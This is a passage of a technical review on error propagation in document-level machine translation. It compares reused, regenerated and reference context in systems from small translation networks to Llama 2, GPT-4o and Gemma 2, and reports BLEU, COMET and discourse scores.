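Two-pass decoding also has drawbacks that could hide a benefit. Its drafts come from a system that ignores context and gets many pronouns wrong, so the model still reads mistakes, even though they have not spread from one sentence to the next. The drafts can also differ from the final text. If the draft of one sentence contains "Taste", the model may write "sie" in the next, while the second pass changes "Taste" to "Schlüssel". Each step is reasonable, but the final pronoun is wrong because "sie" is feminine and "Schlüssel" is masculine.

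With sequential decoding, pronoun F1 was 10 points higher than with no context for the news model and 24 points higher for the subtitle model. Some of that gain comes from the earlier source sentences, which the model also reads, but for these short contexts, the benefit of reading earlier text clearly outweighed any harm from the mistakes in it.

### What a reference context measures

Replacing the system's own translations with the reference raised pronoun F1 from 56.1 to 63.3 for the news model and from 66.4 to 73.7 for the subtitle model. Formality rose from 58.7 to 73.2. These gains may not measure the damage from errors in the context, and the reference scores may not be the best that a perfect system could achieve.

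The gains from reference context probably overstate the damage, as with reference prefixes within a sentence. Gete and Etchegoyhen (2024), in *Promoting Target Data in Context-aware Neural Machine Translation*, give the example of "box", which can be "boîte" (feminine) or "carton" (masculine) in French. If the system writes one and the reference has the other, the system's next pronoun can agree with its own noun and still be counted as an error. Reference context contains the noun used in scoring, so it removes these false errors as well as the real ones.

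The effect should be stronger for formality. Herold and Ney suggest that three sentences may be too few to show whether the German should be formal, whereas a reference context often reveals the human translator's choice. Much of the 14.5-point rise may therefore come from new information rather than from removing errors.

BLEU followed a different pattern. With a reference context, it rose from 37.7 to 39.6 on the subtitles but fell from 33.0 to 32.2 on the news and from 34.6 to 34.1 on the TED talks. On the pronoun items, the news model's BLEU fell by half a point even though its pronoun translations improved. Exposure bias cannot explain these drops, because the models were trained with human-written context, and a reference context is also human-written. Herold and Ney infer that the document-level models' gains on news and TED talks may have little to do with better use of context.

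Two other teams found that using reference translations as context raised BLEU only slightly. Gete and Etchegoyhen tested two systems that read earlier sentences in the target language. When machine translations replaced the reference translations, BLEU fell by 0.7 to 1.0 points in Basque-Spanish and English-Russian translation. They consider this loss minor, but in Basque-Spanish it left both systems slightly below a sentence-level system, at 31.08 and 30.93 against 31.20.

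Mino, Ito and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Use of Target-side Context for Neural Machine Translation*, gave their system a translation of one earlier sentence as context. The system scored 0.02 to 0.53 BLEU higher with the reference translation than with a machine translation, based on the median of five training runs. They point out that even a correct machine translation tends to be simpler and less varied than a human one. They therefore trained another system on a mixture of human and machine-translated context, much as scheduled sampling does within a sentence. This system, given only machine-translated context at test time, scored higher in four of six tests than the original system did with reference context.

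A system's BLEU score with reference context is therefore not a true upper bound, and the difference the context makes does not measure error propagation alone. The comparison still shows that the models could use better context, at least for pronouns and formality. Researchers have since run similar comparisons with large language models such as GPT-4o and Gemma 2.

### A collapse with long context

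Herold and Ney (2023), in *Improving Long Context Document-Level Machine Translation*, extended the context beyond two earlier sentences to 1,000 tokens. They trained on whole documents and split only documents that exceeded this length. They compared full-segment and sequential decoding on the news test set, where a sentence-level system scored 32.8 BLEU.

| Model | Context | Full segment | Sequential |
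|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 sentences | 33.4 | 33.0 |
| Standard | 1,000 tokens | 29.5 | 23.1 |
| With added attention within each sentence | 1,000 tokens | 30.0 | 22.2 |
| With attention limited to a window | 1,000 tokens | 31.5 | 33.1 |

For the standard model with long context, sequential decoding scored 6.4 points below full-segment decoding. Herold and Ney attribute this gap to short inputs rather than error propagation, even though the system reads hundreds of tokens of its own output. Sequential decoding starts with one source sentence, then supplies two, then three, and a model trained on whole documents handles such short inputs badly.

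The design of the comparison supports them. In full-segment decoding the model also reads everything it has written so far, so by the end of a document it has read about as much of its own output as in sequential decoding. The main difference is that full-segment decoding supplies the whole source document from the start, while sequential decoding adds it one sentence at a time. The model's reading of its own output therefore cannot by itself explain the gap. Propagation may still have made the gap worse, since a badly translated opening becomes context for everything after it. Scores for each position in the document would help to separate the two effects, because having little source text should do most harm at the beginning and accumulated errors at the end.

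Full-segment decoding, at 29.5, still scored below sentence-level translation. Sentences in the translation sometimes stopped matching those in the source. Attention, which sets how strongly the network draws on each token, also became less focused. The share of attention to the source that fell on the sentence being translated dropped from 76% with one sentence of context to 47% with 1,000 tokens.

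Herold and Ney's own design limits each token's attention to a window of 20 tokens on either side of the matching position. Sequential decoding recovered to 33.1 with this window. They attribute the recovery to better handling of short inputs, but the evidence is not conclusive because the window also limits how directly earlier mistakes can affect a new sentence.

Independent experiments confirm that models translate worse at lengths they were not trained on. *Rethinking Document-level Neural Machine Translation* (2020) reports that a model trained only on documents does badly on short passages, that one trained only on sentences does badly on long ones, and that mixing lengths in training fixes both problems. Zhang, Gu and colleagues also varied the training lengths in *Addressing the Length Bias Problem in Document-Level Neural Machine Translation* (2023), which raised BLEU on parliamentary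 debates from 33.58 to 34.37.

The same team tested a sliding window that drops the oldest sentences but keeps the system's recent translations. Compared with cutting long documents into separate pieces, this lowered BLEU by about half a point on TED talks and news and made no difference on the debates. Error propagation could explain the small losses, but so could the change in how much text the model reads at each step.

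Length remains a concern with large language models. *Doc2FRC* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) divides documents into chunks of 256 to 512 tokens in both training and use, so that the lengths match. Even before this training, chunking raised the BLEU score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from 25.88 to 30.00 when translating out of English, but made almost no difference when translating into English. By default, the system reads earlier source text but none of its own translations, as Zhang and colleagues' system did in 2018. The stated reasons this time are control over length and faster decoding.

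## Arabic to English with Llama 2: reusing or regenerating the context

Herold and Ney's small translation networks lost little quality when they read their own earlier translations. Wu, Vu and colleagues tested the same practice in *Adapting Large Language Models for Document-Level Machine Translation* (2024), using models more than a hundred times larger. Some of these models wrote nearly all of their output in the wrong language, a failure known as off-target translation.

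### The models and the prompt

The researchers started from three open language models with 7 billion parameters each. Llama 2's training text was mostly English, while BLOOM's covered many languages. Vicuna is a version of Llama 2 with extra training in following instructions. They trained each model further in two stages. The first used 100 million tokens of ordinary documents in each of ten languages. The second used TED talks with human translations, about 1,900 talks and 240,000 sentences for each pairing of English with one of nine other languages. For the second stage, they compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts all 7 billion parameters, with LoRA, which leaves the original model fixed and trains about 8 million added parameters.

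The prompt for each sentence contains the three preceding source sentences, each followed by its translation, with every line labelled by language. An instruction to translate comes next, then the current sentence. During training, the three earlier translations are human references. In use, they are the model's own output, and the first sentence of a talk has no context. The model therefore never sees a wrong-language translation in its context during training, which is a clear case of exposure bias.

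Wu and colleagues chose this layout after comparing four. With Llama 2 and LoRA, it averaged 20.2 BLEU on translation between English and German or Chinese. A layout that listed the three source sentences first and their translations afterwards, without an instruction, averaged 15.5.

### Output in the wrong language

They used fastText, a language identification program, to measure how often the output was off-target. The table gives the percentages for translation into English from six of the nine languages and the average for all nine.

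| Source language | Llama 2, LoRA | Llama 2, full | BLOOM, LoRA | BLOOM, full | Vicuna, LoRA | Vicuna, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 87.9 | 87.9 | 2.9 | 54.1 | 88.2 | 94.1 |
| Chinese | 93.1 | 93.6 | 1.6 | 76.4 | 90.5 | 94.6 |
| Japanese | 25.5 | 75.5 | 4.0 | 43.8 | 40.4 | 98.3 |
| Korean | 44.2 | 92.3 | 8.4 | 70.4 | 35.7 | 96.6 |
| Dutch | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| Romanian | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
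| All nine languages | 29.2 | 40.2 | 2.8 | 28.0 | 32.3 | 44.7 |

In the opposite direction, from English to Arabic, the two Llama 2 models wrote in the wrong language less than 0.5% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo, a much larger model, did not have this problem when translating from Arabic to English. With the same prompt layout, it scored 37.2 BLEU, while Llama 2 with LoRA scored 3.9.

Wu and colleagues credit BLOOM's multilingual training for its low failure rates with LoRA. That can only be part of the explanation, because BLOOM failed on more than half of the Arabic sentences after full fine-tuning. Changing the training stages did not help Llama 2. With full fine-tuning, it scored 2.5 BLEU when translating from Arabic after the usual two stages, 1.3 without the first stage, and 2.3 with an extra stage of training on separate sentence pairs.

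### Reuse and regeneration

The researchers suspected that the models were copying their own mistakes, so they compared two ways of supplying the context. They call the normal method reuse. For sentence 12 of a talk, it works as follows:

1. The system looks up its stored translations of sentences 9, 10 and 11.
2. It translates sentence 12 with those translations in the prompt.
3. It stores the result, which will then appear in the prompts for sentences 13, 14 and 15.

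As in Herold and Ney's sequential decoding, an error can spread this way to the end of the talk.

With regeneration, the system translates sentences 9, 10 and 11 again, uses the new translations as context for sentence 12, and then discards them. For sentence 13, it translates 10, 11 and 12 again, even though it has just translated 12.

The paper does not explain what the model reads while it regenerates the context. It may translate sentence 9 without context, then sentence 10 with the new version of 9 in the prompt, then sentence 11 with both. Or it may translate all three without context. In both cases, an error in the translation of sentence 8 or any earlier sentence cannot affect the translation of sentence 12.

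Wu and colleagues report that regeneration takes four times as much computation as reuse, which fits the first procedure better than the second. The first procedure needs four different translations of each sentence, because the sentence has a different amount of context in each position in the window. The second needs only two, one without context and one with it, since the system could store the version without context. However, the second would also take four times as much computation if the program needlessly repeated identical translations.

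Wu and colleagues ran the comparison on Arabic-to-English translation with both Llama 2 models.

| Training | Context | BLEU, by sentence | BLEU, by document | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Reused | 3.9 | 4.1 | 53.9 |
| LoRA | Regenerated | 17.5 | 19.6 | 69.7 |
| Full | Reused | 2.5 | 2.6 | 51.6 |
| Full | Regenerated | 15.9 | 17.4 | 65.0 |

BLEU is the more reliable score here. COMET does not penalize output in the wrong language, as *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) warns. In Wu and colleagues' results, for example, Llama 2 with LoRA scored 66.9 on COMET when translating from Chinese, nearly as high as the regenerated Arabic translations, but its BLEU score was 0.1 and 93.1% of its output was off-target.

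### How far the result supports the explanation

Wu and colleagues conclude that error propagation causes the high off-target rates. Their comparison is a strong test of whether the stored translations did harm, because each pair of results comes from a single trained model translating the same talks, with up to three earlier sentence pairs in the prompt in both cases. The gain therefore cannot be explained by the number of context sentences or by chance differences between training runs. Ruling out the latter matters because the researchers found fine-tuning unstable, and some runs never converged.

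The paper reports no off-target rates for regeneration, but the BLEU scores make it very likely that the models wrote far more English with it. Arabic text shares almost no words with an English reference, so better wording in the few sentences already in English could hardly have raised the score from 3.9 to 17.5.

They also did not test the models with no context or with reference translations as context. Without those results, we can't tell whether regenerated context helped or only did less harm than reused context. If the model had also scored 17.5 with no context, leaving the context out would have worked just as well with a quarter of the computation or less. A run with reference context would have shown how much room for improvement remained. There was probably a lot, because a conventional document-level system with 1.2 billion parameters scored 25.7 on the same talks.

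Regeneration was also tested only on translation from Arabic. The failures in translation from Chinese, Japanese and Korean look similar and may well have the same cause, but that is an assumption.

### Why the wrong language spreads

In Herold and Ney's experiments, neither independent drafts nor regenerated context made much difference. One reason may be that most translation errors affect only a few later sentences, whereas the choice of language affects all of them. A wrong noun, for example, misleads the model when a later pronoun refers to it, but has little effect after that.

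The prompt probably makes the problem worse. In training, the text after the label "English" was always English, so the label and the earlier translations indicated the same language. Once the model has written Arabic after that label, they conflict. After three such sentences, every translation in the prompt is in the wrong language. Wu and colleagues do not report which language the models wrote instead of English, but the source language is the most likely.

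In the two-state model, a is the chance of an error after a correct sentence and b is the chance of an error after a wrong one. The Arabic test set has 12 talks with about 122 sentences each. If a were 6.3% and b were 100%, Llama 2 would never return to English after its first slip. On average, it would write about 15 sentences of each talk in English and the remaining 107 or so in the wrong language, for an off-target rate of 88%. If b were 50% and a stayed the same, the rate would be 11%.

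These values are illustrative, but they also suggest why regenerating the context might only partly fix the problem. If the system starts afresh three sentences back, it can go off-target at any of four sentences, including the current one. If the chance of this is 6.3% at each sentence and the system never recovers, 23% of the final translations would still be off-target.

An average of 88% does not by itself show that errors spread, because a model that failed independently on 88% of sentences would have the same average. Regenerating the context would not have helped such a model much, though. Looking at where the wrong-language sentences fall in each talk would be a more direct test. If errors spread, most talks should begin in English, then switch to the wrong language and stay in it.

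Wang and colleagues, who developed Doc2FRC, measured this kind of persistence for a different failure. They trained Tower, a 7-billion-parameter translation model, to read its own translation of the previous chunk of text, and counted the chunks in which it began repeating the same words. This happened in 22 of 2,206 chunks, about 1%. Of the 19 that were not at the end of a document, 17 were followed by further failures and 2 by a recovery, so b is roughly 89%. In one talk translated into Chinese, the repetition began in the third of 11 chunks and the output never recovered.

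The sample is small, and 20 of the 22 cases were in Korean or Chinese, but it shows that a high b need not lower average quality much if a is low. When translating out of English, the model scored 39.35 BLEU with its previous translation in the context and 39.51 with only the previous source text. Reading its own translation made its choice of terms slightly more consistent.

### Why Dutch and Romanian work

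Llama 2 with LoRA scored about 39 BLEU from both Dutch and Romanian using the same prompt and reuse method. The off-target rate of about 2% may overstate the problem. All six models had rates between 1.8% and 2.0% when translating from Romanian, which suggests that fastText misidentified some of the same short sentences.

The model seems to start writing in the wrong language far less often from these languages than from Arabic, but the published averages don't show whether it also recovers more easily from a slip. If b were 100% in the Dutch talks as well, an off-target rate of 2% would require a first slip only about once in 3,000 sentences. If b were 50%, slips could occur about once in 100 sentences.

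The source language's script may play a part. The four languages with the worst failures (Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean) do not use the Latin alphabet, while the other five do. The pattern is not perfect, since Vicuna with LoRA wrote in the wrong language for 28.0% of the Italian sentences. Whether the model was originally trained on the source language seems to matter less. According to Wu and colleagues, BLOOM's original training data lacked German, yet with LoRA only 2.1% of its translations from German were in the wrong language.

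### Off-target output in newer models

Llama 2 and Vicuna are small models from 2023, so their failure rates provide little evidence of how often current systems fail. It was also unusual for this failure to occur when translating into English. *AFRIDOC-MT* (2025), a study of document translation for African languages, found that language models rarely wrote in the wrong language when translating into English. The models, especially the open ones, did so more often when translating into African languages.

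Newer small models are still sensitive to the language of their context. Li, Xu and Xie (2025), in *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, had Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B answer questions from supplied passages. In one test with the question, instructions and examples all in Chinese, 92.0% of answers were in Chinese when the passages were also in Chinese, but 68.4% were when the passages were in English. This shows that wrong-language text in the context can change the language of the output, though it is not error propagation, because the researchers supplied the foreign text. When the models drifted, they usually drifted into English, even if the passages were in Arabic or Russian. A general preference for English therefore cannot explain why Llama 2 failed to write English.

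*Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined the points at which Qwen3-8B might switch languages, using text chosen to provoke such switches. The most probable next token was in the wrong language 56.74% of the time, so always choosing it would not prevent the error. But the three most probable tokens included one in the right language 99.29% of the time, so the paper proposes blocking tokens from unwanted languages as the model writes. In document translation, this could keep the first wrong-language sentence out of the context without the need to regenerate it.

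The most recent evidence, from *SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026), concerns conversations instead of translation. *SEATauBench* tested GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B and Kimi-K2.5 as customer-service agents in Mandarin and four Southeast Asian languages. The agents almost always used the right language when the conversation stayed in English and only the tool descriptions were translated. Results varied more when the agents had to converse in another language while their instructions and tools remained in English. The experiment did not replace the agents' earlier replies with correct ones, so it cannot show whether one reply in the wrong language makes another more likely. Across 168 runs, using the right language had almost no correlation with how consistently an agent completed the same task across repeated attempts.

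## GPT-4o and Gemma 2: own translations, source text or reference translations as context

Wu and colleagues' experiment with Llama 2 did not show how well the models would have translated with no context, or with correct translations as context. Choudhary, Hida and colleagues tested both, along with the model's own translations as context, in *Exploring Context Strategies in LLMs for Discourse-Aware Machine Translation* (2025). They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, without extra training. Both models date from 2024 and are well behind today's best.

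### Six kinds of context

Let sₙ be the sentence to translate. For each earlier sentence sᵢ, let hᵢ be the model's own translation and rᵢ the human reference translation. The prompt always contains sₙ, and the six conditions differ in what else it contains.

| Condition | Context for sentence n |
|---|---|
| None | – |
| Source | sₙ₋₅, …, sₙ₋₁ |
| Own output | hₙ₋₅, …, hₙ₋₁ |
| Source and own output | (sₙ₋₅, hₙ₋₅), …, (sₙ₋₁, hₙ₋₁) |
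| Reference | rₙ₋₅, …, rₙ₋₁ |
| Source and reference | (sₙ₋₅, rₙ₋₅), …, (sₙ₋₁, rₙ₋₁) |

The two conditions that use the model's own output as context reuse stored translations, as Wu and colleagues' normal method did, so an error can spread to the end of a talk.

The test material was TED talks translated from English into Japanese (5,565 sentences), French (4,866) and German (4,491), plus 3,961 lines of dialogue from seven films, translated into Japanese. Besides BLEU and COMET, the researchers used MuDA, a program that marks words whose translation depends on context. They used its output to compute F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1, for formality, pronouns and lexical cohesion (translating a recurring word consistently).

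In one example, Gemma's own earlier output improved its translation. Without context, Gemma translated "He's like a father figure in my life, you know" into Japanese with the polite ending "desu", although the reference is informal. When the context included an earlier line that Gemma had translated informally, it used the informal "da". If Gemma had made that earlier line polite, relying on it could have kept the sentence too polite.

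### Own translations compared with no context

The table shows the results for TED talks translated into French.

| Context | GPT-4o: BLEU | COMET | Formality | Pronouns | Gemma 2: BLEU | COMET | Formality | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.39 | 80.25 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 28.66 | 78.95 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Source | 32.87 | 80.48 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 27.01 | 78.37 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Own output | 32.51 | 80.44 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 27.84 | 78.80 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
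| Source and own output | 32.64 | 80.43 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 30.18 | 79.31 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Reference | 35.36 | 81.14 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 29.55 | 79.05 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Source and reference | 46.32 | 83.03 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 30.73 | 79.62 | 0.78 | 0.62 |

Choudhary and colleagues conclude that context "universally improves" translation that depends on it. Two models, four test sets and five scores give 40 comparisons between each kind of context and no context. The results without reference translations are as follows.

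| Context | Higher than no context | Equal | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 29 | 4 | 7 |
| Own output | 24 | 5 | 11 |
| Source and own output | 35 | 3 | 2 |

The claim is nearly true when the context combines the source with the model's own output. That combination lowered only two scores, both for Japanese pronouns, and these were based on just 231 marked pronouns in the talks and 108 in the films. The claim is not true for the other two types of context. Source context lowered Gemma's BLEU score from 28.66 to 27.01 in French and from 30.56 to 29.41 in German, and COMET fell as well. With only its own output as context, Gemma's BLEU score in Japanese talks fell from 14.14 to 13.29. Only formality improved in every comparison.

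Many of the differences are small. The paper gives one score per condition, and GPT-4o ran with a setting that makes its word choice partly random, so a gap of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance.

A better way to judge the effect of a model's own output is to compare source context alone with source context plus the model's translations, because only the translations are added. For GPT-4o, adding them lowered BLEU on all four test sets, by 0.03 to 0.41 points, though pronoun F1 in German rose from 0.59 to 0.63. Gemma lost 0.17 BLEU points on the Japanese talks but gained 0.39 on the films, 2.49 on the German set and 3.17 on the French set.

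Some of Gemma's gain may come from seeing the task demonstrated more than from the content of its translations. An English sentence followed by its French translation is a worked example, which may help the model produce output in the right form. This would explain why, in French and German, Gemma scored higher on BLEU and COMET with the source and its own output than with reference translations alone.

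Neither model collapsed as Llama 2 did when translating from Arabic. Mistakes in the context may still have done harm, but if so, its benefits roughly balanced or outweighed the harm. The published scores are averages over whole test sets, so they don't show whether quality fell towards the end of a talk.

Choudhary and colleagues also varied how many earlier sentences Gemma received as context for Japanese, using the source text and its own output. Scores rose as the context grew from three to seven sentences, then levelled off or dipped slightly, and BLEU stayed between 14.05 and 14.4. This is weak evidence about error propagation, because errors can spread through a talk even with only three earlier sentences as context.

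Wang and colleagues found a similar trade-off in the more recent experiment, which used the translation model Tower. On web novels, adding the model's translation of the previous chunk to the source context raised a measure of consistent terminology from 79.81 to 83.73 but lowered BLEU from 27.16 to 26.91. Decoding took about 2.5 times as long on average when the context included earlier translations, because the system had to finish each chunk before starting the next. With source context alone, it could translate all the chunks at once.

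### How reference context reveals wording

Choudhary and colleagues treat the results with reference context as a practical upper bound. As in the older systems, though, part of the gain can come from having the reference translator's wording in the context.

Suppose a text contains the sentences "The ship is ready" and "The ship leaves the port at noon". Both "navire" and "bateau" are good French translations of "ship" here, and the reference uses "navire". A model that has written "bateau" in the first sentence will probably repeat it in the second, giving "Le bateau quitte le port à midi". Without punctuation, this scores 64 BLEU against the reference "Le navire quitte le port à midi". If the context instead contains the reference translation of the first sentence, the model will probably write "navire" and score 100. The score is 36 points higher even though neither context contains a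 mistake.

The discourse scores have the same weakness. MuDA's F1 scores depend on matching the exact words of the reference, which Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge can penalize valid alternatives. Gete and Etchegoyhen give the example of the name Julia, which can become "Dzhuliya" or "Yuliya" in Russian. Either is acceptable if used consistently, but a system that always uses the form not found in the reference will never match the reference. Matching the reference's wording may therefore account for part of the rise in GPT-4o's lexical cohesion score in German, from 0.61 with the source and its own output as context to 0.70 with the source and reference.

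GPT-4o had the largest BLEU gain in French, where replacing its own translations with the reference, while keeping the source, raised the score from 32.64 to 46.32. That is a gain of 13.68 points, and no other combination of model and test set gained more than 2.82. If the gain came from removing errors, the discourse scores should have improved markedly, but formality rose only from 0.81 to 0.82 and pronouns from 0.62 to 0.66. COMET, which is less sensitive to exact wording, rose by 2.60 points, its largest gain in the experiment. The translations may therefore also have improved, though COMET uses the reference too and may give higher scores to output that resembles it.

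The wording revealed by the references doesn't fully explain the jump either. Gemma read the same French references and gained only 0.55 BLEU, and GPT-4o reached only 35.36 when it read the references without the source. GPT-4o may have seen the published French subtitles of these talks during training, and the matched sentence pairs may have helped it recall them. This is a guess, because Choudhary and colleagues do not discuss the jump and OpenAI has not disclosed the training data.

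A fairer test would use two human translations of each talk, one as context and the other for scoring. The context would then be correct without revealing the wording of the reference. Another option is to have people correct the model's own translations and use the corrected versions as context.

### Does good context lead to good translations?

Choudhary and colleagues also tested whether the quality of the context was directly linked to the quality of the next sentence. For Gemma with the source and its own output as context, they correlated the F1 score of each group of five earlier translations with the F1 score of the sentence that followed. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

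| | Japanese | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 0.263 | 0.258 | 0.247 |
| Lexical cohesion | 0.260 | 0.213 | 0.265 |

The correlations are consistent but modest. Squaring them shows that context quality accounts for about 5 to 7% of the variation in the next sentence's score. The researchers interpret the correlations as evidence of "self-supervision", meaning that the model's own good translations guide it towards more good ones.

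Error propagation would produce the same correlations. If good translations tend to follow good ones, bad translations also tend to follow bad ones, and the calculation does not show which tendency produces the correlations.

The correlations could also arise if earlier translations had no effect on later ones. Suppose half the passages are easy, with a 10% chance of an error in each sentence, and half are hard, with a 40% chance. Even if errors within a passage are independent, the share of five consecutive sentences that contain errors will have a correlation of 0.22 with an error in the sixth. Formality could easily cause such a correlation. If a German reference uses the familiar "du" throughout a talk and the model tends to use "Sie", it will repeat the same mistake even if it translates each sentence alone.

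The researchers could check this explanation without producing any new translations, by computing the same correlations for the translations made without context, which cannot influence each other. If those correlations are also around 0.25, differences between passages are enough to explain the result.

Separating guidance from error propagation would take a new experiment. For each sentence, the model would produce four translations, always reading the same earlier source sentences:

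1. With no earlier translations.
2. With its own earlier translations, including their errors.
3. With those translations after a person has corrected the errors and changed nothing else.
4. With the original errors still in place and the same number of harmless changes of wording.

The corrected context should give better results than source text alone if the model's own good translations guide it, and better results than the context with errors if errors propagate. Both effects could occur in the same model. The harmless changes show how much the output varies after any edit. The scoring would have to accept any correct wording, since otherwise an edit that happened to match the reference would look like an improvement.

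### Do the models use the context at all?

A model can only pass on an error from its context if the context influences what it writes. Mohammed and Niculae (2024), in *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?*, tested for this influence in nine open language models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They compared the correct context, which was the five preceding sentences of a TED talk with their human translations, with five sentence pairs from a different document and with random tokens. The table gives BLEU scores in German for five of the models.

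| Model | No context | Correct | From another document | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 9B | 28.6 | 30.8 | 28.8 | 27.9 |
| TowerInstruct 13B | 28.4 | 29.1 | 28.0 | 27.2 |
| TowerBase 7B | 25.8 | 25.6 | 25.9 | 25.7 |
| ALMA 13B | 26.2 | 27.1 | 24.9 | 17.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20.8 | 22.0 | 21.3 | 1.5 |

EuroLLM gained about 2 points from the correct context and almost nothing from unrelated text, so it used some of the content. TowerBase 7B scored about the same with any context. Llama 2 7B and ALMA 13B were clearly not robust to random context, although Mohammed and Niculae describe all the models as robust to it and attribute this to poor use of context. The prompt layout seems to be part of the reason. Llama 2 7B scored 20.1 instead of 1.5 when an instruction to translate followed the random tokens. TowerBase 7B also had trouble with unrelated text in French, scoring 10.8,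 compared with 36.2 with the correct context.

When given correct human translations as context and the added instruction, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 scored only 1.7 BLEU in German. Its output was mostly repeated words or text in the source language. This bears on Wu and colleagues' findings because it shows that Llama 2 can write in the wrong language even when its context contains no mistakes, although reusing such output may make the problem much worse.

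Mohammed and Niculae also added errors to the correct context in a set of pronoun tests, replacing the noun that the pronoun refers to with a random word of a different gender. They changed nothing else, so this is close to the controlled comparison that the correlations lack. Accuracy fell by 3.6 to 7.8 points in German and by 7.0 to 11.3 points in French, so a wrong noun in the context does cause wrong pronouns. But if the models had always made the pronoun agree with the replacement noun, accuracy would have fallen almost to zero. German accuracy was between 26% and 36% with the correct noun, and EuroLLM did just as well with no context. These models seem to have chosen most German pronouns without using the earlier noun.

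A model's training affects how much it uses its context. Wang and colleagues replaced the source context of two versions of Tower with unrelated text in another language. On web novels, the version trained mostly on chunks with two earlier chunks as context lost 5.0 BLEU. The version trained on the same chunks with zero, one and two earlier chunks as context lost only 1.0 BLEU.

GPT-4o follows earlier translations much more closely. Ataee, Huart and Popescu-Belis (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models*, tested it on Bawden and colleagues' English-French pronoun items. In half of these items, the preceding French sentence contains a wrong noun. GPT-4o had to choose between two translations of the next sentence that differ in the pronoun's gender. It chose the one that agreed with the preceding noun, right or wrong, in 88 to 97%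 of cases, depending on the prompt. It did best when told to reason step by step. Choosing between two finished sentences is easier than writing one, so pronouns in GPT-4o's own translations may agree with earlier nouns less reliably.

A model can follow an error in its prompt even when its written reasoning acknowledges the error. *Exposing the Cracks* (2025) tested translation with deliberately corrupted reference information. In one case, the prompt wrongly defined "J'ai la chair de poule", French for "I have goosebumps", as feeling indifferent. The model's written reasoning acknowledged the contradiction, but its translation followed the false definition.

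## Drafting sentences separately, then revising them

One way to keep errors from spreading between drafts is to translate each sentence separately, as in two-pass decoding. A large language model then revises the drafts using the surrounding text as context, a step called automatic post-editing. Unlike the second model in two-pass decoding, this model also reads the draft of the sentence it is revising.

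*Two Intermediate Translations Are Better Than One* (Dong, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what the reviser has to repair. A Chinese text compares competition to a treadmill and uses the same word for the machine in three successive sentences. A language model translating each sentence separately wrote "running machine" in the first and "treadmill" in the other two. Translating the whole passage at once gave "treadmill" all three times but dropped the closing phrase "into new territory".

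### A small translator and a large reviser

Koneru, Exel and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt at this method with language models in *Contextual Refinement of Translations*. DeltaLM, a translation network with 360 million parameters, drafted German translations of English TED talks, and the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 revised them. This division of labour suited the models of 2023 because DeltaLM scored higher alone (30.45 BLEU, against 28.92 for Llama 2 trained on the same talks), while Llama 2 could read much longer passages.

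If sᵢ is a source sentence, dᵢ its draft and yᵢ the revised translation, the two stages for a passage of n sentences are

dᵢ = argmax P(d | sᵢ), for each sentence separately

(y₁, …, yₙ) = argmax P(y₁, …, yₙ | s₁, …, sₙ, d₁, …, dₙ)

A draft can be fluent but wrong, so the reviser needs the source as well as the drafts. A mistake in y₁ can still spread to y₂, but the reviser also has d₂, which that mistake has not affected.

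To learn the task, Llama 2 needed source sentences, flawed drafts and correct translations. DeltaLM could not supply realistic drafts by translating its own training talks, because it had already seen the correct translations and would make unusually few mistakes. Koneru et al. solved this in three steps:

1. They divided the training data into two halves.
2. They trained one copy of the translator on each half.
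3. Each copy translated the half it had not seen.

This gave them drafts with typical machine errors for all of the roughly 261,000 training sentences. They then trained Llama 2 with LoRA to produce the human translation from the source and the draft. Without this training, Llama 2 made the drafts worse, lowering BLEU from 30.45 to 27.26. But the method does not remove exposure bias, because the reviser never reads its own revisions during training.

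### Regenerating or reusing the revisions

Koneru and colleagues tested on 14 talks (3,637 sentences) chosen for their many words whose translation depends on context. They compared several ways of moving through a talk, including a "batched" window, which regenerates the context for each sentence, going back up to 256 source tokens, and a "continuous" window, which reuses the revisions already made. COMET scores here range from 0 to 1.

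| Method | BLEU | COMET | Pronoun F1 | Formality F1 | Lexical cohesion F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts without revision | 30.45 | 0.8179 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Revision of each sentence alone | 31.71 | 0.8330 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Revision in separate chunks | 31.47 | 0.8306 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Batched window (regeneration) | 31.77 | 0.8300 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Continuous window (reuse) | 31.85 | 0.8298 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
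| Human translation as context | 34.59 | 0.8347 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Revising each sentence alone raises BLEU and COMET nearly as much as revising with context. Context helps mainly with pronouns and formality.

Reuse did little harm compared with regeneration, and the BLEU and COMET scores were almost identical. Reuse did worse on pronouns and lexical cohesion but slightly better on formality, probably because a system that reads its own earlier "du" tends to keep using it. Its weakest result was on lexical cohesion, where it scored below even the unrevised drafts.

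Error propagation may not explain these losses. When the system reused its earlier output instead of regenerating it, pronoun precision (the share of the system's pronouns that matched the reference) went from 68% to 69%, while recall (the share of the reference's pronouns that the system reproduced) fell from 83% to 72%. For lexical cohesion, precision went from 61% to 62% and recall from 77% to 64%. If wrong pronouns had replaced right ones, as "sie" replaces "er" after "Taste", both precision and recall should have fallen. The reviser may instead have rephrased sentences or left words out, but Koneru et al. did not investigate the cause.

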